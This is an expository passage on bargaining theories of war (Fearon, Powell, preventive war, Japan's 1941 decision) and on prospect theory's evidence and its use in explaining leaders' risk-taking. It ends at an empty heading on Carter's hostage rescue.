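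Uncertainty about strength makes war even more likely. *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War* assumes both sides are risk-neutral, lets B's cost range from 0 to 1, and averages over every possible strength and cost for A. In this model, the chance of war is about 21 percent if both sides know the odds of victory and about 34 percent if each knows only its own estimate.

B cannot prevent all this just by telling A how willing it is to fight. If a tough statement led A to demand less, every B would make one, including those that would never fight, so A learns nothing from such statements. Fearon shows that if making a statement does not itself change either side's payoffs, A makes the same demand and runs the same risk of war as it would have if B had said nothing, provided that A does not choose between demands at random.

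In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect. The German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Mobilizing troops is more convincing than a warning because a bluffing government might not dare to do it. But such a signal is convincing partly because it creates a real risk of war.

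Optimism can also shrink the range of possible settlements. Suppose both sides believe they will probably win, and war again costs each of them 0.1. Two risk-neutral states can still find a settlement if each puts its chance of victory at 60 percent, but not if both are more confident. Two states with square-root utility can each believe they have an 80 percent chance of victory and still prefer an even split to war.

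Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at 50 percent. Japan had a more accurate estimate because it had better intelligence, but revealing that intelligence would have endangered its plan of attack. If we assume that Russia was certain of winning and use the costs from the example, two risk-neutral governments could not have reached a settlement that both preferred to war. Two governments with square-root utility could have, but only if Russia received between 81 and 84 percent.

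Fearon is cautious about explaining such disagreements by secret information alone. If secret information often mattered, a rational government should become less confident of victory when its opponent refuses to back down, since the opponent may know something it doesn't. He knew of no clear case of this in any crisis. Leaders often revise their estimates of an opponent's willingness to fight, but apparently not their estimates of its ability to win. Ordinary errors of judgment may therefore be a more common cause of excessive optimism than secret information.

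War that arises because a government's cost of fighting is secret can in principle be avoided. Baliga and Sjöström point out that if both sides know the odds of winning, a mediator can propose shares in proportion to military strength. Risk-neutral and risk-averse governments will accept this proposal, whatever their costs of fighting. In the example, A risks war because it can issue an ultimatum and hopes to get more than the mediator would give it.

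The mediator has a harder task if strength itself is secret. Strong states will accept only large shares, and weak states will claim to be strong to get them. The only way to discourage false claims is to attach a risk of war to the larger share. Baliga and Sjöström report that no bargaining procedure can then guarantee peace if no single division would satisfy both sides when each is as strong as it could possibly be. With square-root utility, an even split may satisfy both, because each side will accept it if it puts its own chance of victory at 80 percent or less.

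Private information does not make war certain either. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining an individual war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the risk-neutral example, A makes the same demand in all 100 crises and 40 of them end in war, so we could not predict which 40 even if we measured A's attitude to risk perfectly.

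Fearon's other main explanation of war is that a state expecting to grow stronger cannot commit to honoring today's settlement later. A wide range of possible settlements does little to prevent war if the states don't trust a settlement to last.

### Does the balance of power change the chance of war?

Some scholars think an even balance of power is safest because it restrains everyone, while others think a large imbalance is safest because the weaker side would be foolish to fight. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, explains why both could be partly right. As a state grows weaker, it becomes more willing to accept any given demand, but its rival also demands more.

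In the risk-neutral version of Fearon's model, a shift in power does not change the chance of war, because A's demand rises by exactly as much as B's willingness to concede. If A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 70 percent, B will concede another 20 percent of the territory, and A raises its demand from 70 to 90 percent. The same versions of B fight as before, so the chance of war is still 40 percent. Theorists call this neutrality. It fails at the extremes because A cannot demand more than all of the territory. IGCC (2025), the University of California's institute on global conflict, presents as current theory the general idea that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war.

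The effects need not cancel if one side is risk-averse. The table uses the same costs as before and square-root utility for the risk-averse side.

| Risk-averse side | War if A's odds are 30% | War if A's odds are 50% | War if A's odds are 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| A only | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| B only | 23% | 11% | 0% |

When only B is risk-averse, A demands more as it gets stronger, but war becomes less likely. A's demands leave B with so little territory that each additional bit matters a lot to it, so a small concession can satisfy B even if it would not mind fighting much. An outside power that armed A would therefore make war less likely but leave B with a worse peace. If neither side were risk-averse, arming A would change only the terms of the settlement.

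When only A is risk-averse, war is least likely if each side has an even chance of winning. If A is weak, it has so little that it will take more risk to gain extra territory. If A is strong, it has less to fear from war because it will probably win.

A shift in the odds of victory can leave the risk of war unchanged even when the states are not risk-neutral. This happens when the change in what A can demand exactly matches the change in what B will accept, and some pairs of curved utility functions meet this condition at particular odds. Two risk-neutral states can fail to meet it. For example, if each side chooses how much effort to put into a war, evenly matched states fight hardest, so war is most costly at even odds and A is more careful about provoking one.

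The existing division of territory also matters. In Powell's model, two states that are risk-neutral or risk-averse take turns making offers, and either can attack instead of continuing to bargain. Each is unsure how willing the other is to fight. If the existing division is close to the expected outcome of a war, neither has enough to gain by fighting, and the chance of war is zero. The chance of war generally rises as the gap between the two grows. An even balance of power is therefore safest only if the territory is also evenly divided, and a very strong state that already has most of the territory may pose no danger.

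Statistical studies disagree about how the distribution of power affects the risk of war. Powell lists some that find an even balance safer, some that find an imbalance safer, one that finds different answers for the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and some that find no significant relationship. If his model is right, this disagreement is unsurprising in studies that measure how power is distributed but not who already has what.

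## Do states that are falling behind take bigger risks?

In Fearon's basic model, each side's odds of victory stay the same. If a government expects its odds to get worse, it may attack even if it dislikes gambling and would be content to keep what it has. This is a preventive war. Baliga and Sjöström distinguish it from a preemptive war, which a state starts because it fears an immediate attack. A declining state may start a preventive war without expecting anyone to attack it. In Fearon's account, it fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

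### Why a cautious state might attack

In a simple model, two states dispute a good worth 1 in each of two periods. In each period, the rising state offers a division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole good from then on, and fighting lowers the declining state's payoff by c, once. The declining state's chance of winning falls from p₁ in the first period to p₂ in the second.

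Attacking now is worth 2p₁ − c to the declining state. If it waits, a war in the second period will be worth only p₂ − c, and the rising state will offer a settlement worth exactly that. For the first period, the rising state can offer at most the whole good, which is worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + p₂ − c, and the declining state attacks if

2p₁ − c > 1 + p₂ − c, or 2p₁ − p₂ > 1

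The commitment problem is that the rising state could promise better terms for the second period but would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. The table uses a war cost of 0.1.

| Chance of winning now | Chance later | 2p₁ − p₂ | Value of attacking | Most that waiting can be worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | Attack |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 | Settlement |
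| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 | Settlement |

The state in the last row has already declined, so it has nothing to gain by hurrying.

The cost of war, c, drops out of the condition because the declining state loses c whether it fights now or waits. If it waits, the rising state offers it c less in the second period.

The curvature of utility doesn't affect the decision to attack either. Having everything has a utility of 1 and having nothing a utility of 0, whatever the shape of the curve. The comparison includes only one partial share, in the second period, and the rising state sets it so that its utility to the declining state equals p₂ − c, which is 0.3 in the first row. A risk-neutral state would get 30 percent of the good and a state with square-root utility only 9 percent, but both would value their share at 0.3, so both attack. Risk aversion widens the range of settlements in the second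 period, but the rising state takes all of the benefit.

Where peace is possible, attitudes to risk still affect how much the rising state must concede to secure it. In the second row, the rising state has to make the first period worth 0.8 to its rival. It must therefore concede 80 percent of the good if the rival is risk-neutral and 64 percent if the rival has square-root utility.

The result also depends on who makes the offers. Suppose that the declining state in the first row can make the final demand in the second period, and that war would lower the rising state's payoff by 0.1 as well. A risk-neutral rising state would concede half the good. Waiting would then be worth up to 1.5 to a risk-neutral declining state, the same as attacking. A rising state with square-root utility would concede 75 percent, which makes waiting clearly better. Risk aversion in the rising state can therefore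 avert a preventive war, but only if the declining state will still be able to exploit it.

Kim and Morrow give risk a larger role in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992). They argue that a rising state should win concessions as it grows, so a predictable shift in power does not by itself give either side a reason to fight. In their model, war results from how the two sides evaluate its changing risks. For typical parameter values, the rising state is more willing to fight when it is more risk-acceptant, when it is less satisfied with what it has, and when war is less destructive.

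### Can the rising state buy peace?

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a more general condition, in which bargaining breaks down if power shifts by more than the two sides together would lose by fighting. If war permanently destroys a fraction d of the disputed good and both states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth of the good, the threshold is 25 percentage points. If it would destroy half, the threshold is 100 points, which no shift can exceed.

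It matters whether the damage from war is permanent. Baliga and Sjöström treat it as a one-time loss, which is trivial to a very patient state compared with a permanent gain. In their model, any lasting shift in power therefore rules out permanent peace if the states are patient enough.

A rising state could try to borrow against its future wealth and pay off its rival now. Baliga and Sjöström point out that if long-term contracts are impossible, the lender has no more reason than the rival to trust the rising state. The rising state could also limit its own future strength. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why more states don't do this, since governments have sometimes accepted demilitarized zones or abandoned weapons programs to avoid an attack.

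Some concessions make the problem worse because control of the conceded territory would affect who won the next war. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. In one of Baliga and Sjöström's examples, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the challenger's chance of winning is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share of the territory. If the challenger begins with less than a sixth of the territory and cannot commit to staying peaceful, war is unavoidable, because any concession big enough to satisfy it would leave the other side worse off than fighting would.

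Fighting also may not stop a state from falling behind, because the rising state may continue to rise if both survive. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 ended without total military victory for either side. In their model, large and rapid shifts in power are necessary for war but not sufficient.

### Wars that followed decline, and declines without war

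The political scientist Dale Copeland makes the strongest historical case for the danger of decline in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). He argues that a rising state has no reason to attack, because it could win more easily by waiting. The state most likely to start a major war is a dominant military power that expects to decline. Where there are several great powers, a declining state needs a large military lead to take on the others. Where there are only two, it may attack even if it is equal or somewhat weaker. Copeland holds that before both world wars Germany's leaders waited to attack until they saw their country declining, and that a declining great power brought on each of the seven other major wars he examines, all before 1900.

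Kim and Morrow doubt that states choose major wars, because no government starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. They argue that shifts in power cause small wars, some of which grow when other great powers join.

*Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011) examined declines instead of wars. It found 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of shares of world output and stayed down for at least five years. According to MacDonald and Parent's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, declining powers retrenched, or cut their commitments to fit their reduced means, in 11 to 15 of the 18 cases. War broke out near the change in rank in one to four cases. Declining powers were 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute. Over five years, their military personnel fell by 0.8 percent, while those of other great powers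 grew by 2.1 percent. Their military spending grew by 2.2 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for other great powers. Parent told the University of Notre Dame that these states knew a fight would end badly for them.

Both findings could be true. Suppose history contained 20 declines and three major wars, each started by a different declining state. Someone who studied the wars would find that a declining state started every one, while someone who studied the declines would find that 85 percent ended without a major war.

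The two studies also define decline differently. Copeland studies states that are still strong but expect to weaken, as in the first row of the table. MacDonald and Parent study states that have already been overtaken, which may be closer to the last row. A government that starts a preventive war before its rival overtakes it might therefore never appear in their data as a declining power.

Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, complains that relying on economic output leaves out Germany's fear of decline in 1914. After its defeat by Japan in 1905, Russia had reduced its ambitions in East Asia, settled its old rivalry with Britain and recovered quickly. In 1912 it began a military buildup that it planned to complete in 1917. The success of Russia's retrenchment frightened Germany. On 7 July 1914, Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, talked to an aide about how fast Russia's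 military power was growing. But Zelikow thinks Bethmann was trying to support Austria-Hungary at that point, not planning a preventive war.

Zelikow would replace the economic data with a list of periods in which governments seriously debated their own decline. He expects such a list would still support MacDonald and Parent's main argument, even if it were three times as long.

The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* gives a much more alarming figure. It lists 16 cases in the last 500 years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power, and 12 of them ended in war. These are contests for the leading position, whereas MacDonald and Parent include any lasting loss of rank among the great powers. The figure also covers wars that the rising power started, so it does not measure how often decline leads states to gamble.

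Whether retrenchment is safe depends partly on the rising state. Joshua Shifrinson argues, according to The Federalist (2019), that a rising state is less likely to prey on a declining one that can still inflict heavy losses in its own defense. A declining state may therefore be fairly secure if it gives up distant commitments but keeps a strong army, though cutting the army too far may invite the demands it feared.

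### The dispute over peaking powers

A 2018 essay in The American Interest discussed whether a state dissatisfied with the international order is more dangerous while rising or once it is declining. In their book *Danger Zone* (2022), Hal Brands and Michael Beckley answer that the most dangerous state is a "peaking power", one that has risen quickly but whose growth is slowing while its rivals unite against it. Its leaders have acquired large ambitions and see their chance of achieving them disappearing. Brands and Beckley use Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941 as warnings about China.

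Oriana Skylar Mastro and Derek Scissors replied in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that China had not reached its peak and had time to wait. If they are right, the theory does not fit China's situation, but much of it could still be correct. In the two-period model, slower economic growth gives a state a reason to attack only if it lowers the state's chance of winning later. A country's armed forces can keep gaining on a rival's after its economy slows.

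Zelikow describes two periods of decline under Mao Zedong in which China behaved differently. During the famine and industrial failure of the Great Leap Forward, from 1958 to 1962, China completed its break with the Soviet Union and attacked India. After the Cultural Revolution had destabilized the country, Mao retrenched and sought better relations with the United States. But the attack on India may have had little to do with decline. Baliga and Sjöström cite an account in which it grew out of competitive troop movements along a border that the two countries had never jointly defined.

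### Japan in 1941

Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and bought most of its oil from the United States. In July 1941 its troops moved into southern Indochina, a French colony. The United States froze Japan's assets, Britain and the Dutch followed, and the oil soon stopped. At the end of July, the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told Emperor Hirohito that Japan's stocks would last about two years, or a year and a half if it went to war. He thought this was a reason to strike soon but admitted he was not sure Japan would win.

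The naval balance was about to get worse too. Congress had approved a huge expansion of the US fleet in 1940, and Japanese planners expected their own navy to fall from about 70 percent of American strength in 1941 to 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944.

On 6 September, Japan's leaders agreed to prepare for war and set a deadline of early October for diplomacy. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe could not persuade the army to withdraw from China, and he resigned in mid-October. Army Minister Hideki Tojo replaced him. On 1 November, the leaders considered whether to avoid war and endure the shortages, fight at once, or prepare for war while negotiations continued. The finance minister doubted that the United States would attack if Japan held back. Nagano answered that a better moment for war would not come. They chose to negotiate until the end of the month, and Tojo warned a few days later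 that Japan would become a third-class country within two or three years if it did nothing. On 26 November, the United States asked Japan to withdraw from China and Indochina. On 1 December, the leaders approved the war.

Japan's leaders were not confident of victory. Nagano expected to do well for two years and would not predict what would happen after that. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told Konoe in 1940 that he could succeed for six months or a year but had no confidence in a longer war. In the summer of 1941, a government institute simulated a war with the United States and concluded that Japan would lose. The leaders hoped to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and defend a ring of islands until Germany defeated Britain and the Americans grew tired of fighting.

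Preventive logic explains the timing of Japan's attack well, since Japanese officials discussed the date in terms of oil and ships. But in the two-period model, a state with less than an even chance of winning would never attack, because 2p₁ would be below 1. The model assumes the rising state is willing to offer everything in the first period, but the United States offered Japan much less.

If the offer is limited, attitudes to risk matter again. Suppose Japan's chance of winning was 0.3 in 1941 and would soon be 0.1, and that war cost 0.1. Attacking is then worth 0.5, and a settlement in the second period is worth nothing. If the American terms leave Japan with 30 percent of what it wants in the first period, a risk-neutral Japan values them at 0.3 and attacks. A risk-averse Japan with square-root utility values the same terms at 0.55, so it waits. Risk aversion could therefore have stopped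 this kind of preventive war, but not the war in the first row of the table.

On another reading, Japan's leaders fought to avoid a loss. They compared the American terms with the empire they already had, so the terms looked worse to them than they would have looked to leaders with no empire to lose.

Domestic politics may explain why Japan's leaders never accepted a withdrawal from China, which might have restored the oil. The army had lost many men there and would not admit that the campaign had failed. The navy had justified its budget for years by preparing to fight the United States, so its admirals could not easily tell the cabinet that they would lose. In October, army officials suggested that they might reconsider if the navy said openly that it could not fight, but the navy left the decision to Konoe. The decline in Japan's oil supply was therefore partly a result of its own policy,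 and the leaders treated it as unavoidable because no faction would accept the consequences of reversing it.

### Slow, sudden and reversible decline

A slow decline gives the rising state more time to compensate the declining one. In a three-period version of the model, the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.3, with a war cost of 0.1. Attacking at the start is worth 1.7 to the declining state. If its chance drops straight to 0.3 after the first period, waiting is worth at most 1.5, so it attacks. If its chance falls to 0.45 and then to 0.3, waiting can be worth up to 1.8, more than attacking at the start.

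Decline is also less dangerous when it may be reversible. In the first row of the table, the chance of winning drops from 0.8 to 0.4. If the state thinks it is more likely than not to return to 0.8 in the second period, waiting is the better choice. Copeland likewise expects major war to be more likely when leaders see their decline as both deep and inevitable. Six of the 15 powers that MacDonald and Parent count as possible retrenchers regained their former rank, so recovery is fairly common.

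MacDonald and Parent found that the faster a power fell, the more it retrenched and the less likely it was to start or escalate disputes. This seems at first to contradict the model, but they measured falls that had already happened. In the historical cases that best fit preventive war, Germany in Copeland's account and to some extent Japan, leaders forecast a steep and lasting fall while their armed forces were still strong. There are few such cases, and scholars know about them mainly because war followed. A list of major wars leaves out decisions like the one Americans made between 1949 and 1954, when they could see their nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union shrinking, considered a preventive war, and decided against it.

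## Do people, and politicians, take more risks when they face losses?

By one interpretation, Japan's leaders went to war in 1941 because they saw the American terms as a loss. The idea that people gamble to avoid losses comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and based on questionnaires about imaginary gambles. The best-known pair of problems used amounts in Israeli pounds, and 3,000 pounds was about a month's income for a typical family. Ninety-five people answered each problem.

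| Choice | Took the sure thing | Took the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 3,000 for certain, or have an 80 percent chance of gaining 4,000 | 80% | 20% |
| Lose 3,000 for certain, or have an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 | 8% | 92% |

The gamble's average outcome is a gain of 3,200 in one problem and a loss of 3,200 in the other. Most people chose a smaller, certain gain over the gamble, but accepted a larger expected loss for a one-in-five chance of losing nothing.

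Expected utility theory could explain both choices with a curve that is concave above a person's present wealth and convex below it. But in another pair of problems, one group imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more, and 84 percent took the sure 500. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69 percent gambled. Both groups were choosing between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, so no utility curve for final amounts can explain why most of the first group took the sure option and most of the second gambled.

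### How the theory works

Prospect theory divides a decision into two phases. In the first, which the 1979 paper called editing, a person simplifies the options and sorts the outcomes into gains and losses from a reference point. The reference point is often what the person has now, but it can be what they expected to have. People also ignore whatever the options have in common, which is why the two groups ignored the 1,000 or 2,000 they had already received.

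The wording of a problem can change the reference point, an effect psychologists call framing. In a problem Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. When the options described lives saved, 72 percent of participants preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the options described deaths, only 22 percent chose the same sure program, now described as 400 people dying.

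In the second phase, the person values the edited options. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated how this works from the choices of 25 graduate students, who compared gambles with sure amounts in three one-hour sessions. The value of a gain or loss of x dollars was

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss

The exponent of 0.88 makes the curve concave for gains and convex for losses, so a second loss of $100 hurts slightly less than the first. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. Both numbers are median estimates. The students typically accepted an even chance of losing $100 only if the other half of the gamble paid at least $202.

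The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

The median value of c was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which gives the following weights.

| Probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 4% |
| 5% | 13% | 11% |
| 50% | 42% | 45% |
| 80% | 61% | 67% |
| 95% | 79% | 85% |

A decision weight is how much a probability counts in a person's choice, which can differ from what the person believes the odds are. The students saw the exact probabilities on a screen, but a person can know that a loss has a 5 percent chance and still choose as if the chance were higher.

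With these parameters, the probability weights explain the choices in the original pair of problems better than the value curve does. On the curve alone, an 80 percent chance of gaining 4,000 is worth a sure 3,104, so people should take the gamble over a sure 3,000. When the 80 percent chance is weighted as only 61 percent, the gamble is worth a sure 2,270, so they should take the sure 3,000. For losses, the gamble is as bad as a sure loss of 3,104 on the curve alone. With the weights, it is only as bad as a sure loss of 2,533, so people should prefer it to losing 3,000 for certain.

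### When losses make people cautious

People overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, so their attitudes to risk follow a fourfold pattern. The table shows the sure amount that the median student in the 1992 experiment valued as much as each gamble.

| Gamble | Average | Equivalent sure amount | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of gaining $100 | +$95 | +$78 | Risk-averse |
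| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | Risk-acceptant |
| 5% chance of gaining $100 | +$5 | +$14 | Risk-acceptant |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | Risk-averse |

All 25 students mostly avoided risk when gains were likely and accepted it when losses were likely, and 22 of them showed the full pattern. The pattern in the last row is why people buy insurance. A 1 percent chance of losing $400 costs $4 on average, but the median student found it as bad as losing $14 for certain.

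Under prospect theory, losses do not always make people take risks. Jack Levy (2003), in *Applications of Prospect Theory to Political Science*, summarizes the theory as risk aversion over gains and risk acceptance over losses, but adds that people do not respond to probabilities in a linear way. Scholars who apply the theory to foreign policy often leave out this last point. With the theory's 1992 parameters, a person choosing between a sure loss and a chance of a bigger one switches from gambling to caution when the probability of the bigger loss falls below about 25 percent.

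If a leader in a crisis can either back down and lose 100 or stand firm with a 1 percent chance of losing 10,000, the average loss is 100 either way. But under the formula, standing firm is as bad as a sure loss of about 255, so the leader backs down.

Prospect theory gives less guidance when the danger is nuclear war. Tversky and Kahneman predicted caution about unlikely losses only if the outcomes were not extreme. They also warned that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it. They considered their formula a good approximation only for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent.

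The students showed no general trait of risk aversion either. Their caution about likely gains was almost unrelated to their caution about likely losses, with correlations averaging 0.05. Noise explains part of this weak relationship, since answers to the same problem in different sessions had a correlation of only 0.55. But if leaders resemble the students, a leader who refuses a promising gamble to gain territory may still take a desperate one to keep what he has.

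### One war, two reference points

Suppose a government has lost a province worth 100 and could fight to recover it. The war would cost 20, win or lose. A risk-neutral leader would fight if the chance of victory were above 20 percent. For a leader who followed prospect theory with the 1992 parameters, the answer would depend on whether he still thought of the province as his. (When a gamble has two possible losses, the worse one gets the weight for its own probability and the other gets the rest.)

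| Leader | Peace | Victory | Defeat | Chance of victory he needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | −100 | −20 | −120 | 20% |
| Still counts the province as his | −100 | −20 | −120 | 7% |
| Has accepted losing it | 0 | +80 | −20 | 37% |

The last two rows describe the same man considering the same war. In the first, every outcome leaves him below his reference point, so he is in the domain of losses and will fight a war he is very likely to lose. In the second, loss aversion makes him more cautious than the risk-neutral leader, because losing 20 matters more than twice as much to him as gaining 20.

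The rival who took the province may already count it as his own. A compromise would then look like a loss to both sides, which makes it harder to find than in Fearon's model, where the two sides divide a prize.

The parameters come from choices about small sums of money, so the 7 and the 37 should not be taken literally. Finding the reference point is a bigger difficulty. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that no formal theory of framing existed. Their theory describes how people choose once they have a reference point, but it cannot be used to predict what that point will be. An analyst who picks the reference point after seeing the decision could therefore use the theory to explain either war or peace.

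### Do the findings hold up?

The basic findings are among the more reliable ones in psychology. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of the 20 original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currency and the amounts. The original results replicated for 94 percent of the problems and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between problems, though most of the effects were smaller than in 1979. One comparison starts people with either 1,000 or 2,000 but keeps the final outcomes identical, and its result replicated in every country.

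The reversal between gains and losses was less dependable. It appeared in every country when people chose between a sure 3,000 and an 80 percent chance of 4,000, but results varied when the probabilities were small. In 1979, 72 percent of participants preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining 5,000 to a sure gain of 5, while 83 percent preferred a sure loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. Ruggeri and colleagues found this reversal to be significant in only 12 of the 19 countries. Foreign policy scholars tend to leave out this small-probability half of the pattern, which varies more from place to place.

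They also found that about 47 percent of the pairs of choices fitted only prospect theory, 44 percent fitted both prospect theory and expected utility theory, and 9 percent fitted neither. Even if a majority in a survey follows prospect theory, a particular leader may not, which matters when predicting that leader's decision.

Their study did not measure loss aversion, but a 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Brown and colleagues did. Across 607 estimates from 150 articles, the average loss-aversion coefficient was about 1.96, a little below the 1992 estimate of 2.25.

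The economist Ryan Oprea raised a more basic challenge, also in 2024. He asked people to value payments that involved no risk but were broken into parts to resemble gambles. They made much the same "errors" as with real gambles, which Oprea took to suggest that the usual patterns come mostly from the difficulty of the task rather than from feelings about risk. In 2025, Daniel Banki and colleagues replied that about three-quarters of Oprea's participants had got at least one comprehension question wrong. They reported that participants who understood the instructions showed the patterns in the gambles but largely not in the riskless tasks.

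If Oprea is right, the theory might still describe how leaders choose, because decisions about war are complex. But a leader with good staff work and time to think might then behave differently from a student in an experiment.

### Legislators, officials and cadets

People who make important decisions for a living can show these patterns too. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 professional money managers a pair of bets on the stock market, and 53 percent made choices inconsistent with maximizing expected utility. They also cite an experiment in which experienced oil executives showed the fourfold pattern for large imaginary sums.

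Studies of politicians mostly agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, tested Dutch members of parliament on well-known gambles for real money and on hypothetical political decisions. The politicians departed from expected utility theory in the way prospect theory predicts, though somewhat less than other people. In an earlier experiment, *How politicians make decisions under risk*, politicians also violated expected utility theory, but they were less risk-averse over gains and less risk-acceptant over losses than students.

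Lior Sheffer and colleagues found no such advantage. They gave the disease problem to 155 legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and its wording strongly affected their choices. In a later round with about 380 legislators, the politicians were more likely than ordinary citizens to persist with a course that had already cost a lot, and to keep a policy because the question described it as the status quo. Both tendencies could matter in a war that is going badly, although the first pushes a leader to continue whether or not continuing is a gamble.

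*In a league of their own*, by Vis and Stolwijk, compared Dutch local politicians with students and found little difference. In their account of earlier research, Sheffer's group found no gap between politicians and the public, Alex Mintz and his colleagues found mostly differences, and Jonathan Renshon's results fell in between. The study by Mintz's group is the closest to war, because it compared students with military officers who were deciding how to respond to terrorism.

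A broader meta-analysis by Joshua Kertzer (2022) combines 162 experimental treatments that researchers had given to both elites and ordinary citizens, on many political subjects besides risk. Kertzer concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences in how the two groups make decisions. This makes it reasonable to start from experiments on the public, but it is weaker evidence about loss framing, since many of the treatments did not test that.

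Linde and Vis's other finding, which may matter more for war, is that politicians appeared to judge gains and losses more by votes than by policy. A decision can bring gains in one respect and losses in another, so a leader whose country is doing well might gamble abroad because he is losing support at home. A researcher who looked only at the country's position would expect him to be cautious.

There is less evidence on soldiers. Bell, Engel and colleagues (2018), in *Risk preferences in future military leaders*, surveyed more than 1,000 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. This group included 87 percent of the cadets in their class who became officers. In one question, the cadets chose between a sure $150 and a gamble with equal chances of paying $300 or $40, an average of $170. Across questions on several subjects, the cadets were risk-averse on average.

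That result is consistent with prospect theory, which predicts risk aversion for a gamble like this one, where every outcome is a gain. It also suggests that people who choose a dangerous profession do not necessarily like gambling with money. But the payoffs were hypothetical, and most of the cadets were second-year students, decades away from advising a president on whether to go to war.

### From small stakes to war

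In an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata, high stakes did not make people weight small probabilities correctly. It is the best test that Tversky and Kahneman describe of critics' long-held suspicion that people would choose more rationally if the stakes were high enough. The experiment took place in Beijing, where the researchers could afford to offer students very large rewards. The best-paid group earned about three times their normal monthly income in a single session, but they still valued a 5 percent chance of winning at about three times its average payoff. They showed little risk aversion when the chance of winning was moderate or high, perhaps because the experimenters asked them to name a selling price, and people tend to set those high.

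All the Beijing bets were for gains. An experimenter can give a participant three months' income but cannot ethically take it away. High-stakes experiments are therefore hardest to run on the claim that matters most for war, that people gamble when they face a severe loss. Experiments with imaginary losses can show whether a person tends to take or avoid risks, but not whether that tendency would persist when the person faced the prospect of 100,000 deaths.

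War also differs from these experiments because nobody tells a leader the odds. Tversky and Kahneman cite research in which people preferred to bet on events in their own field of expertise rather than on a chance device with matched odds, even though the odds in their field were vague. A general might prefer a campaign he thinks he understands to a lottery with the same chance of success. This would make him more willing to fight even if he did not see himself as losing anything.

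Leaders also hear more than one description of a problem, whereas each participant in the disease experiment saw the outcomes described either as lives saved or as deaths. In a cabinet, one minister may describe a settlement as saving most of the country while another describes it as surrendering a province. The experiments above give no reliable estimate of how much framing matters after such an argument, and framing could favor whichever minister describes the options last.

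O'Neill's objection about scales also applies to prospect theory's value curve, but the framing experiments avoid it. If people choose differently when only the description of the final outcomes changes, no scale can make their choices consistent with a fixed utility for each outcome.

But that evidence requires showing the same decision to different people in two versions. A historian sees each decision only once, in the terms the leaders used. To argue that a leader gambled because he faced a loss, the historian needs evidence of the leader's reference point from before the decision, such as diaries or minutes of meetings. The historian cannot infer the reference point from the gamble itself.

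## Does history show leaders gambling to avoid losses?

A historian who applies prospect theory has to establish the leader's reference point, how risky the options were, and whether the leader would have made the same choice without any special reaction to losses. McDermott (1998) attempted this in *Risk-Taking in International Politics* for decisions by US presidents Dwight Eisenhower and Jimmy Carter. She compared a decision each man made when things were going well for him with one he made when they were going badly, so temperament alone could not explain a difference.

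McDermott judged a president's position from opinion polls, memoirs, interviews and votes in Congress. She compares this to reading a thermometer. If it is a hundred degrees outside, we can assume a person feels hot without knowing much about him.

Presidents rarely put probabilities on their options, so she ranked the options by the spread of their outcomes. One option is riskier than another if its best outcome is better and its worst outcome is worse. Prospect theory predicts that leaders will prefer a narrow spread when they are doing well and a wide one when they are losing.

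However, the option with the widest spread of outcomes may also have the best average outcome, and then a risk-neutral leader would choose it too. A choice that fits prospect theory is therefore good evidence for the theory only if expected utility theory predicts a different choice.

### Carter's hostage rescue

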